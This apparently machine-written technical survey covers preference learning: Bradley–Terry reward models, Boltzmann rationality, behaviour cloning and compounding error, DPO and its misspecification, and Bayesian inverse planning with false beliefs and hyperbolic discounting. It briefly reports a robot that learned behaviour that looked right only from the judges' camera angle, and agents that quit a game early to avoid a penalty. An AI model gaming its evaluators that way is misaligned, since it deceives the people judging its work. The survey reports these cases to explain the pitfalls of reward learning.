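# Learning preferences by fitting behaviour or by modelling the agent's internal state

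## What is being learned, and two ways to learn it

Preference-based reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system infers what someone wants from that person's comparisons, choices or actions, and then learns to act on it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the system tries things out, receives a score for each attempt, and adjusts its behaviour to raise its scores. Somebody has to write the rule that produces those scores. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* that this often takes a lot of prior knowledge about the task. Hand-written rules have also backfired. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, mention agents that left a game early to avoid a penalty. Learning from preferences removes the need to write the rule, which helps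 with tasks like a backflip, where few people could write a formula for a good attempt but most can tell which of two is better.

The *observed agent* is the person or other decision maker whose preferences are being learned. The *learner* is the system that infers those preferences and acts on them. It can infer them in two ways. A *direct behaviour model* predicts what the observed agent will do or choose without explaining why. An *internal-state model* explains the behaviour by the observed agent's internal state, such as goals, beliefs or a bias. The difference matters most in situations the data do not cover, where a direct model can only extrapolate from past behaviour and an internal-state model relies on an explanation that may be wrong.

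### From comparisons to a policy

A *state* is the situation at one moment, such as the position and speed of every joint of a simulated robot. An *action* is what the agent does next. A *policy* is a rule that gives each available action a probability in each state. A *reward function* gives each pair of state and action a number, which here represents how much the observed agent wants to take that action in that state. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a run of behaviour, though many methods discount later rewards so that they count for less. A complete run is a *trajectory*, and a short stretch of one is a *segment*.

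A lot of later work builds on the procedure that Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) developed for simulated robots and Atari games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. The current policy acts in the simulator, and the software cuts pairs of one- to two-second segments from the resulting trajectories and shows them to a judge as film clips. The judge marks one clip as better, marks both as equally good, or says they can't be compared, in which case the pair is discarded. The learner then fits a neural network, the reward model, so that the clips the judge preferred tend to have higher total predicted reward. Meanwhile, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to collect as much predicted reward as it can, which produces new behaviour and new clips to compare.

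The judges were contractors who had read a one- or two-sentence description of the task. They took three to five seconds on average to judge a pair, and each task required between half an hour and five hours of human time. None of them had to perform the task themselves, which is a great advantage when the robot has many joints and a body unlike a human's.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* instead uses observations of an agent performing the task. The learner looks for a reward function that would make the agent's actions sensible.

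### The Bradley–Terry model

Judges are not perfectly consistent, so the learner needs a rule that links rewards to answers and leaves room for error. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability of preferring one segment is a logistic function of the difference in reward:

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(\sigma_1) - R(\sigma_2))}}$$

Here $R(\sigma)$ is the sum of the rewards in segment $\sigma$, and $\succ$ means "preferred to". Suppose the reward model gives one clip of a walking robot a total of 3 and another a total of 2. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that the judge will prefer the first clip is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%. A difference of 2 gives 88%, and equal totals give 50%. Totals of 103 and 102 also give 73%, because only the difference matters.

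The learner fits the rewards by choosing the values that make the recorded answers most probable. It does this by minimising a loss, which is the negative logarithm of each answer's predicted probability, summed over all answers. If the judge prefers the first clip, that answer adds −ln 0.73, or 0.31, to the loss. If the judge prefers the second, the answer adds 1.31, and the fit raises the second clip's total relative to the first's. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences.

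Christiano and colleagues changed the formula in one way, by assuming that a judge answers at random 10% of the time. In the original formula, the chance of a wrong answer shrinks towards zero as the difference grows, but real judges sometimes make mistakes even in clear cases. With the change, the formula gives a 71% chance of a right answer for a difference of 1, and never more than 95%, however large the difference.

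The Bradley–Terry model dates from 1952 and is still the default. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, propose a new way to track uncertainty about the reward and so choose better pairs to show the judge. They still use Bradley–Terry to link the reward to the judge's answer, and describe it as the typical choice.

### Boltzmann rationality

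The same formula covers far more than pairs of clips. A *Boltzmann-rational* agent picks each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so that costlier mistakes are rarer. For an option $c$ from a set $C$:

$$P(c) = \frac{e^{\beta\, r(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta\, r(c')}}$$

The coefficient $\beta$ measures how rational the agent is. At zero the agent chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows it becomes nearly certain to choose the best option. With two segments and $\beta = 1$, this is the Bradley–Terry model. Raising $\beta$ to 2 increases the predicted probability of choosing the better segment in the earlier example, where the rewards differ by 1, from 73% to 88%. Doubling $\beta$ has the same effect as doubling every reward, so we cannot tell from comparisons alone whether an agent chooses more carefully or has stronger preferences. Kaufmann and colleagues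 note that estimating $\beta$ requires a calibration reward, meaning some cases where the learner already knows the reward. When the options are single actions within a longer task, the value in the exponent has to include the rewards that each action makes possible later.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use this rule to bring comparisons and demonstrations under one model. A judge comparing two segments picks one of them. A person demonstrating a task picks, in effect, from every trajectory they could have carried out. Switching a robot off is also a choice, because the alternative was to let it carry on, so the learner can infer that stopping had the higher reward. The set of options changes from case to case. In a demonstration it isn't written down, and a learner that guesses it wrongly may infer the wrong reward. Jeon and colleagues also offer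 a justification for the exponential form. If the learner knows only that the agent's choices come, on average, within a fixed margin of the best reward, the Boltzmann rule is the maximum-entropy distribution, meaning the one that adds the least further information.

### A scale of increasing structure

Direct behaviour models and internal-state models are opposite ends of a scale. Approaches lower in the table give the learner a more structured model of the observed agent.

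| Approach | What the learner fits | What it takes for granted about the observed agent |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the action | A map from states to actions | Future behaviour resembles the recorded behaviour |
| Predict the choice | A map from pairs of segments to answers | Future answers resemble the recorded answers |
| Infer a reward plus random noise | A reward function, sometimes also $\beta$ | Choices follow one stable reward; errors are unsystematic |
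| Add beliefs and biases | A reward function together with beliefs or a way of planning | Errors have a particular form |
| Add the process of deciding | A reward function together with a mechanism of choice | The mechanism leaves measurable traces |

Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to predict the action. In *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026), one of the models of human drivers is a neural network that maps the driving situation directly to the vehicle's control action. Predicting the choice without a reward function is less common. Kaufmann and colleagues report one attempt, in which Abramson and colleagues trained a model to generate the judges' feedback and used its output as the reward. This approach did worse than a variant of Bradley–Terry. One result does not rule the approach out, but it helps explain why most methods use a reward function to predict the choice.

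The terms "black-box" and "grey-box" mark the same contrast. *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (human–robot interaction; Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) applies them to a self-driving car that has to plan around a human driver. The black-box learner fits a neural network that predicts the human's next moves from the recent movements of both cars and the self-driving car's plan. The grey-box learner assumes that the driver maximises a weighted sum of features, such as distance from the other car, position in the lane and forward progress. It estimates the weights by inverse reinforcement learning, then predicts the human's moves by working out what a driver with those weights would do. The self-driving car plans its route in the same way with either learner, so the only difference is how the human's moves are predicted. The first two rows of the table are black-box approaches,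 and the remaining rows are grey-box to varying degrees.

A learner that models beliefs and biases no longer treats every error as noise. It represents what the observed agent believes, or the agent's *planner*, which is the possibly biased procedure that turns a reward function into actions. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) objects that inverse reinforcement learning usually rests on strong assumptions about how much of the environment the person can observe. If a driver turns into a closed road, the learner will infer that the driver wanted to be there, unless it allows for the driver not knowing the road was closed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) deals with an observed agent that is still learning which actions bring reward. In one of its two models, the agent is Boltzmann-rational with respect to reward estimates that change with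 experience, so an early choice may reflect a poor estimate and be weak evidence of what the agent wants. Models of beliefs and biases need support from something other than the observed behaviour, because the same behaviour fits many combinations of reward function and planner.

A model of the decision process also describes how the choice comes about. *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (2020) derives Boltzmann-type choice probabilities from a mechanism inside the decision maker. The mechanism builds on the drift-diffusion model, in which noisy evidence accumulates until the decision maker chooses an option.

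### What the standard reward model already assumes

A Bradley–Terry reward model is a simple model of the judge, though it can look like a plain fit to the judge's answers. It assumes that the judge has one stable reward and that the answers reflect it with unsystematic noise.

The single reward has testable consequences. If a judge usually prefers A to B and B to C, then A has a higher total reward than B, and B than C, so the formula predicts that the judge will choose A over C more often than A over B or B over C. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that people's preferences sometimes run in a circle, because a different attribute decides each comparison. No assignment of rewards reproduces a circle, so the model is then *misspecified*, meaning that it matches the observed agent under no setting of its parameters. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*,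 observes that human preferences drift while a reward function returns a fixed number for a given state and action, and that judges may shift as they work through many examples which the model treats as independent. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that summing rewards over a segment without discounting amounts to modelling a judge who does not care when in the clip things happen.

A single reward is harder to defend when the comparisons come from several judges. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), pooling their answers produces a score that depends on whose comparisons are in the sample and how the loss function weights them, rather than a neutral human preference.

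*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) uses a small example to show what it means to treat the noise as "unsystematic". A person can walk to work by route A, B or C, and B is the shortest. The person takes A four days in a row. A Boltzmann model with a known, fixed reward still predicts B for the fifth day with high confidence, because it treats each day's detour as an independent random error. A learner that can revise the reward avoids this mistake but makes another by concluding that the person likes route A, when habit would explain the walks just as well. Laidlaw and Dragan instead apply the exponential rule to whole policies rather than single trajectories, so that the person's earlier choices count as evidence about later ones.

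Judges make consistent errors too. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a robot that learned behaviour that looked right only from the judges' camera angle. Because the judges erred in the same direction every time, the error did not average out as noise and became part of the fitted reward.

In defence of the Bradley–Terry model, *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends reading it as a local approximation to a complicated feedback process, not as a claim that human values are literally scalar or logistic. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) also found that Boltzmann noise with a learned $\beta$ can approximate many known systematic biases. But a local approximation is good for segments like those the judge saw, and training a policy on the reward tends to produce different kinds of segments.

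### Two costs: data and assumptions

Every approach on the scale requires data, assumptions about the observed agent, or both. Laidlaw and Dragan describe this trade-off for models of human behaviour generally. Imitation learning can handle systematic departures from optimal behaviour, but it needs a large amount of human data from the environment where the learner will work, and what it learns may not carry over to another. A model that assumes people follow a reward with Boltzmann noise can predict behaviour in new environments from little data, if people are close to optimal there.

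Zhou and Biyik note that each answer to a comparison yields at most one bit of information, so even ten ideal answers could single out one reward function from no more than about a thousand candidates. A demonstration usually rules out more candidates, but learning from it requires assuming that the person can perform the task tolerably well and that the learner knows what else the person could have done.

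Laidlaw and Dragan add that using a reward function makes a method more efficient only if the function has few adjustable parameters, and that a highly flexible one becomes equivalent to imitation learning and loses the advantage. A reward model that is a large neural network is therefore closer to fitting behaviour directly than its formula suggests.

When the grey-box model's assumptions are false, more data of the same kind makes the learner more certain of whichever wrong weights fit best, without correcting the model. Swamy and colleagues expect the assumptions to be false in the normal case, because no choice of weights will make the model predict exactly how real people act.

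## Fitting the behaviour directly

A learner without a trustworthy model of the observed agent can fit the recorded behaviour instead. It can imitate the agent's actions, predict a judge's answers, or use those answers to train a policy without fitting a reward function first. All three rely on supervised learning, which adjusts a network's parameters until its outputs match a set of examples.

### Imitating actions

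*Behaviour cloning* needs a record of the states the observed agent was in and the action it took in each one. The learner adjusts a policy $\pi$ to give the recorded actions a high probability, by minimising

$$L(\pi) = -\sum_{(s,a)} \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

where $s$ is a recorded state and $a$ the action the agent took there. This is the loss used to fit a reward model, with actions in place of the judge's answers. For continuous actions, such as a steering angle, the learner can instead minimise the squared distance between the policy's action and the recorded one. Neither loss refers to what the agent wanted.

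Language models begin their training by fitting behaviour directly. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) treats learning to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text as a special case of behaviour cloning.

### Why small errors grow

The cloning loss covers only the states that the observed agent visited. Once the policy is in control, its own actions determine which states come next. If a self-driving car drifts towards the verge, the recordings contain few examples of how to steer back, because careful drivers seldom drift there. The policy is then more likely to make another mistake, which takes it further from the states in the recordings.

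Suppose the policy makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ in states like those in the data, and acts for $T$ steps. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, we would expect $\varepsilon T$ of them. But a mistake at step $t$ can spoil all the $T-t$ steps that follow. Summing $\varepsilon(T-t)$ over all steps gives about $\varepsilon T^2/2$, which grows with the square of the task's length. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a general bound: if the loss at each step is between 0 and 1, the policy's total loss exceeds the observed agent's by at most $\varepsilon T^2$. On some tasks the excess does grow quadratically.

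They also cite an example by Kääriäinen with an exact formula. A model learns to predict each item in a sequence from the correct previous item, then has to continue from its own output. The expected number of mistakes is

$$\frac{T}{2} + \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon}$$

With an error rate of 1%, this works out as follows:

| Steps | Mistakes if each step were independent | Mistakes when the model continues from its own output |
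|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 1.9 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 9.4 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 28.7 |

Going from 10 steps to 20 almost quadruples the mistakes. The growth slows later because, in this example, the chance of a mistake at any one step never exceeds a half.

To remedy this, Ross and colleagues propose DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The learner runs its current policy, and the observed agent says what they would have done in each state the policy reached. The learner adds these answers to the data, trains again and repeats. Training on this on-policy data, rather than purely off-policy data, teaches the policy to recover from its own mistakes. The excess cost is then of order $u\varepsilon T$, where $u$ is the most that a single mistake can add to the total cost if the observed agent takes over straight afterwards. If the agent can recover within a few steps, $u$ is small and the excess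 cost grows only in proportion to $T$, but if a mistake is irreversible, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the advantage disappears. DAgger also needs the observed agent to be available during training, so it can't be used with old recordings alone. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) still describes it as a standard method, and uses a variant called HG-DAgger.

Later work has shown that the quadratic growth occurs only under some conditions. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyses how many demonstrations a learner needs, rather than starting from a fixed error rate, and shows that with the logarithmic loss given above, this number can grow in proportion to $T$ instead of $T^2$. The log-probabilities of the actions add up to the log-probability of the agent's choices over the whole run, so this loss controls how well the policy matches complete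 runs as well as single steps. The result requires an observed agent who always does the same thing in the same state, a set of candidate policies that includes the agent's own, and a policy that uses the same parameters at every step. People rarely meet the first condition, and the paper shows that for an agent whose actions vary, quadratic growth can return unless mistakes are easy to recover from.

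The problem can be much worse with continuous actions. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a stable system, where the effects of a disturbance die away by themselves. The proof covers any policy whose action is a smooth, deterministic function of the state, if the learner has only demonstrations. In a simulation of one such system, sending random or zero commands eventually worked better than any learned policy.

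The result also applies to inverse reinforcement learning when the learner can't try actions in the environment, so inferring a reward does not by itself avoid the problem. But the result depends on the learner not knowing how the environment responds to its actions, so it may not apply to a learner with an accurate simulator.

Simchowitz and colleagues find that action chunking and diffusion policies, both already popular in robotics, help. With action chunking, the policy commits to several actions at a time and so has fewer occasions to react to its own errors. A diffusion policy generates an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. Demonstrations that cover a wider range of states also help. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) argues from the same lower bound that a different learning procedure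 would not be enough, so it changes how the robot executes actions and how people collect data.

### Predicting which segment the judge will choose

When the data are comparisons, the behaviour to fit is the judge's answer. A choice predictor is a network that takes in two segments and outputs the probability $\hat P$ that the judge will prefer the first. If $\sigma^+$ is the segment the judge chose and $\sigma^-$ the one the judge rejected, the loss is

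$$L(\hat P) = -\sum_{(\sigma^+,\sigma^-)} \log \hat P(\sigma^+ \succ \sigma^-)$$

A Bradley–Terry reward model minimises the same loss, but has to calculate $\hat P$ from the difference between two sums of rewards. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (An, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) drops that restriction because a judge may consider only part of a clip. Its network turns each step into a vector, combines the vectors and computes a preference score from the result, so no step needs its own reward.

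How much this frees the learner from assumptions depends on the network's design. A network that gives each segment a single score and compares the scores still can't reproduce circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, but one that takes both segments as input together can.

The extra flexibility is a drawback when there are few answers to learn from. An and colleagues found that their predictor could change its answer sharply between two almost identical segments. They corrected this by adding a second term to the loss, which penalises the predictor when its probability for a pair of largely overlapping segments is far from 50%, since no judge could tell the two apart.

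### Turning predicted choices into a policy

A choice predictor ranks segments but doesn't say how to act. An and colleagues train a policy on its rankings by assuming that a good policy acts more like the preferred segment than the rejected one. They define $d(\pi,\sigma)$ as the average distance between the actions in a segment and the actions the policy would take in the same states. The loss for one comparison is

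$$L(\pi) = -\log \frac{e^{-d(\pi,\sigma^+)}}{e^{-d(\pi,\sigma^+)} + e^{-\lambda d(\pi,\sigma^-)}}$$

The loss falls as the policy moves towards the preferred segment and away from the rejected one. With $\lambda = 1$, a policy could move away from both by the same amount without increasing the loss. A value below 1 gives more weight to the distance from the preferred segment.

The full procedure fits the predictor to 100 to 500 human comparisons, uses it to label pairs of segments drawn from a much larger set of unlabelled trajectories, and trains the policy on those labels. Policies are scored on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is an expert. On simulated walking and running tasks, the resulting policies averaged 78.8, compared with 67.8 for the best method with a reward model. On a task where a robot hand manipulates a pen, the averages were 75.7 and 48.0. The method with a reward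 model did slightly better on some individual tasks.

These results don't show that the Bradley–Terry assumption was at fault. An and colleagues suspect that the other methods did badly on the pen task because they must learn the long-term value of actions, which is hard for a hand with 24 joints to control. Even the methods that had the true reward averaged no more than 52.6 on this task, so a better model of the judge would not have closed the gap. The procedure also assumes that judges prefer a segment for its actions. But the two segments can come from different trajectories, and a judge may prefer one because the robot started in a better position. The policy will still learn to copy that segment's actions.

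### Direct Preference Optimization

Kaufmann and colleagues note that hardly anyone trained policies directly on human feedback for a long time, until language models revived the idea. The best-known method is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, developed as a replacement for the two-stage procedure of fitting a reward model and then training a policy on it. With language models, the judge compares responses to the same prompt, and the second stage also keeps the policy close to a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the same model before this training. For a prompt $x$ and response $y$, the second stage maximises

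$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference, and $\tau$ sets the penalty for moving. (Rafailov and colleagues write $\tau$ as β, but it is not the rationality coefficient of a Boltzmann-rational agent.)

This problem has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by the exponential of its reward:

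$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\tau}$$

The term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Calculating it would mean summing over every possible response, which is impractical. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \tau \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \tau \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same $\tau \log Z(x)$, and it cancels. What remains is a loss that involves only the policy. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, it is

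$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l))}}, \qquad \hat r(x,y) = \tau \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The quantity $\hat r$ is the *implicit reward*. Suppose $\tau = 1$, and training has doubled the probability of the preferred response and halved that of the rejected one. The implicit rewards are then $\log 2$ and $-\log 2$, and the predicted probability that the judge prefers the preferred response is 80%. With $\tau = 0.1$, the same changes would give only 53%, so the policy has to change much more to fit the same answers.

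DPO therefore needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning, and it doesn't require generating new responses during training. In the original experiments, on models of up to six billion parameters, human raters preferred its summaries of forum posts to those from the two-stage procedure 58% of the time. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the same derivation and describes DPO as simpler to implement and more stable to train.

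### Skipping the reward model is not the same as skipping the model of the judge

DPO is "direct" in that it doesn't train a separate reward model, but its derivation uses the Bradley–Terry formula, so it makes the same assumptions about the judge as that formula. Whether a method trains a reward model is a separate question from whether it models the judge's internal state.

| Method | Separate reward model? | What it assumes about the judge |
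|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Yes | One stable reward, summed over the segment, with unsystematic noise |
| DPO | No | One stable reward for each response to a prompt, with unsystematic noise |
| An and colleagues | No | Future answers resemble recorded ones, and preferred segments contain better actions |
| Reward learning with a model of the judge's beliefs | Usually | Answers depend on the reward and on particular beliefs |

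Contrastive preference learning also trains without a reward model, but it makes a different assumption about what the judge compares. Replacing a Bradley–Terry reward model with DPO will not help if judges' preferences are cyclic (A over B, B over C, and C over A) or consistently biased. The choice between a Bradley–Terry reward model and DPO depends on how much computation each needs and on how well the fitted reward works for new responses.

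Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the implicit reward can represent any preferences a Bradley–Terry reward can. The proof requires a policy that can give the responses any probabilities, but a real network has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show what can go wrong with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The policy has one parameter $\theta$ and chooses the responses with probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. It starts at $\theta = 0$, where all three are equally likely. Suppose almost all the comparisons are between the first response and the third. The judge usually prefers the first, so DPO raises $\theta$, which also lowers the probability of the second. At $\theta = 0.1$ the probabilities are 37%,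 30% and 33%. The second response, which has the highest reward, is now the least likely, and the average reward has fallen from 1 to 0.97.

This can happen even with unlimited data from a judge who follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly. The policy can't express the judge's reward, and the mix of comparisons determines which wrong reward it learns. Gopalan and colleagues propose a successor to DPO, AuxDPO, which adds variables to the loss so that the fitted reward is not limited to what the policy can express. In their tests on language models, AuxDPO matched held-out human preferences better than DPO did.

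Explicit and implicit rewards generalise differently even when trained on the same data with the same loss. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained both kinds from the same six language models. The implicit rewards relied more on the particular words in a response and were usually less accurate on paraphrased or translated responses. When the subject changed to mathematics or code, they did at least as well as the explicit rewards.

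In another experiment, they trained an implicit reward model to recognise routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The model distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99% of the time but generated no correct route. A DPO policy's accuracy on held-out comparisons is therefore poor evidence of how well it will act.

### What direct fitting takes for granted

A direct behaviour model makes few assumptions about the observed agent's mind, but it assumes that new situations will resemble the training data. These situations are states for a clone and pairs of segments for a choice predictor. The learner's own actions can break this assumption, as happens with compounding error.

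Fitting behaviour directly also assumes that the observed agent's habits stay fixed. If the agent was still learning during the recordings, the fitted policy will mix clumsy early attempts with skilled later ones. If a driver becomes more cautious around self-driving cars after a near miss, a policy fitted to the old recordings will predict the driver's behaviour wrongly, and nothing in it shows which parts of that behaviour should change.

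Using the fitted behaviour to choose actions also assumes that the behaviour is worth reproducing. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant, which should recognise common programming mistakes but make them less often than people do. An and colleagues compared their method with plain cloning on a simulated walking robot, and the clone copied the movements the judge had rejected as well as those the judge liked. Learning from comparisons weakens this assumption, because the judge can rank behaviour that nobody wants to copy outright, but the learner still reproduces the judge's errors. Kaufmann and colleagues add that people often don't demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine.

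### When direct fitting is enough

Direct fitting works well for predicting what someone will do in familiar situations. If a system predicts a driver's next move and then observes the real one, each prediction starts from a true state, so errors don't build up. Forecasting many steps ahead is harder, because each prediction becomes the input to the next. Direct fitting can also be enough to train a policy to act, if the observed agent is good at the task and the data cover the states the policy will reach, or if the agent can correct the policy during training.

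Fitting behaviour directly is a poor choice when the situation will change in ways the data don't cover. Recordings of a commuter's drive to work can predict tomorrow's route, but they are little help if the office moves across town. An inferred reward, such as a dislike of motorways and a wish to arrive by nine, could still apply. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) raise the related objection that we can't explain imitated behaviour in terms of the values behind it. They instead learn a separate reward for each value, and the weight each agent gives that value, in simulations of firefighting and route choice.

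Direct fitting also can't correct the observed agent's mistakes, because the data don't label them as mistakes. A model trained to imitate the driver who turned into a closed road will make the same turn. To do better than the agent, a learner needs information that distinguishes what the agent wanted from what it did. A judge's comparisons provide some of this information when the judge can recognise a better attempt. When the judge shares the agent's false belief, or the learner has only the agent's actions, the learner needs a model of how the agent makes mistakes.

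## Writing down a model of the agent's beliefs and biases

A learner that has a model of how the observed agent makes mistakes can learn from those mistakes instead of copying them. The most direct way to provide this model is to write it by hand. The designer lists the beliefs and biases the agent might have and works out how each would affect its actions. The learner then infers which combination of preferences, beliefs and biases best explains the agent's actions. Cognitive scientists call this *inverse planning*, because it works backwards from actions to the state of mind behind them. As *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) explains, they also use it as a model of how people work out what others think and want.

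### The procedure

1. Name the hidden variables, which are the things that influence the agent's actions but that the learner can't see. They usually include the reward function, the agent's beliefs, the noisiness of its choices and the strength of any bias.
2. Write down the probability of each action for every setting of these variables.
3. Give each setting a prior probability, meaning how likely it is before the learner has seen any behaviour.
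4. Multiply each setting's prior by the probability it gives to the observed actions, then rescale the results so that they add up to one.

This is Bayes' rule. If $\theta$ is one complete setting of the hidden variables, its probability after the learner has seen actions $a_1$ to $a_T$ is

$$P(\theta \mid a_{1:T}) \propto P(\theta) \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(a_t \mid s_t, \theta)$$

The result is called the posterior. The learner calculates how likely a preference is by adding up the posterior probabilities of all the settings that include it.

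Beliefs enter the model in the second step. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) uses the Boltzmann rule, but an action's value depends on the estimated cost of the best plan that begins with it and reaches the goal. That plan starts from the state the agent *believes* it is in. The lower the cost, the more likely the action. A traveller who thinks a bridge has collapsed will therefore probably take the ferry, even if the bridge is fine. The model also needs a rule for how the agent revises its belief when it sees something new.

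### A worked example with two cafés

Suppose someone walks past café B to café C, which is further away, and we want to know which café they prefer. Before the walk, we think either preference is equally likely. We also think there is a 20% chance that they wrongly believe B is closed, whichever café they prefer. They go to C with probability 0.9 if they prefer C or think B is closed, and otherwise with probability 0.1. There are four possible settings:

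| Prefers | Thinks B is | Prior | Probability of walking to C | Prior × probability | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | open | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.62 |
| C | closed | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| B | closed | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| B | open | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

The first two rows add up to a 78% probability that the person prefers C. A model that left out beliefs would give 90%. The difference grows when the person makes the same walk again:

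| What we have seen | P(prefers C), without beliefs | P(prefers C), with beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One walk to C | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Five walks to C | over 0.999 | 0.83 |
| Five walks, then one more after reading the "open" sign at B | over 0.999 | 0.98 |

In the model with beliefs, seeing the person repeat the walk never raises the probability that they prefer C above 5/6. More walks rule out a person who prefers B and knows that it is open, but someone who prefers B and thinks it is closed would walk to C just as often as someone who prefers C. These two possibilities keep their prior weights of 0.1 and 0.5, so the limit is 0.5/0.6, or 5/6. This limit depends entirely on the prior, and would have been 2/3 if we had started with a 50% chance of the false belief.

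The walk after reading the sign is much more informative, because a false belief can no longer explain it. Even with only one earlier walk, it would have raised the probability that the person prefers C to 0.97. If they had instead gone into B after the five walks, that probability would have fallen to 0.36. A designer who can choose what data to collect should therefore look for situations where the agent's beliefs are known, rather than for more examples of the same choice.

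The calculation also assumes that the belief lasts through all five walks. If the person might notice customers inside B on the way past, the model needs to include that possibility, and later walks would be stronger evidence.

### False beliefs and temptation

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, inferred the preferences of agents that may have false beliefs and may give in to temptation. They give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict this person's smoking very well and still be wrong about what they value.

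The agent walks around a gridworld, a map made of squares, looking for somewhere to eat. It can choose a vegetarian café, a noodle shop or either of two branches of a donut shop. The hidden variables are the reward of each restaurant, the agent's beliefs about which are open, the noise in its choices, how strongly it discounts the future, and whether it foresees its own changes of mind. Each has a uniform prior, so every value in a fixed range starts out equally likely.

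The agent's bias is *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward $U$ that is $d$ steps away is worth

$$\frac{U}{1+kd}$$

where $k$ sets the strength of the discounting. With $k = 1$ per day, $100 now is worth more than $110 tomorrow, which counts as only $55. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44, slightly more than the $3.23 for $100 in 30 days. The agent plans to wait for the larger sum, then changes its mind when day 30 arrives. An agent that discounts by a constant percentage per day never does this, because the passing of a day raises both values by the same factor.

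A *naive* agent doesn't foresee these changes of mind, while a *sophisticated* agent does. Suppose that $k = 1$ per step, donuts are worth 6 and a meal at the vegetarian café is worth 10. The donut shop is three steps away, and the café is one step further along the same road. At the start, the discounted values are 6/4 = 1.5 for the donuts and 10/5 = 2 for the café, so the naive agent sets off for the café. When it reaches the donut shop, the donuts are worth 6 and the café only 5, so it stops for donuts instead.

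The sophisticated agent knows that it will stop for donuts if it takes the short route. If another route reaches the café in five steps without passing the shop, that route is worth 10/6, or 1.67, which is more than 1.5, so the agent takes the longer route.

With these numbers, and ignoring noise, a naive agent sets off for the café but stops for donuts only if the café is worth between 1.25 and 2 times as much as the donuts. If the café were worth less, the agent would plan to eat donuts from the start, and if it were worth more, it would continue to the café. In Evans and colleagues' gridworld, the learner similarly inferred from one such walk that the agent was either very noisy or naive, and that a naive agent must prefer the café, though not by much.

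False beliefs can also explain an agent's behaviour. An agent that takes the long way round to the café may be avoiding temptation. But if that route passes a closed noodle shop, the agent may instead have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed. The posterior gives both explanations some probability. It also links the belief to the preference, because a high reward for noodles is plausible only if the agent thought the shop was open.

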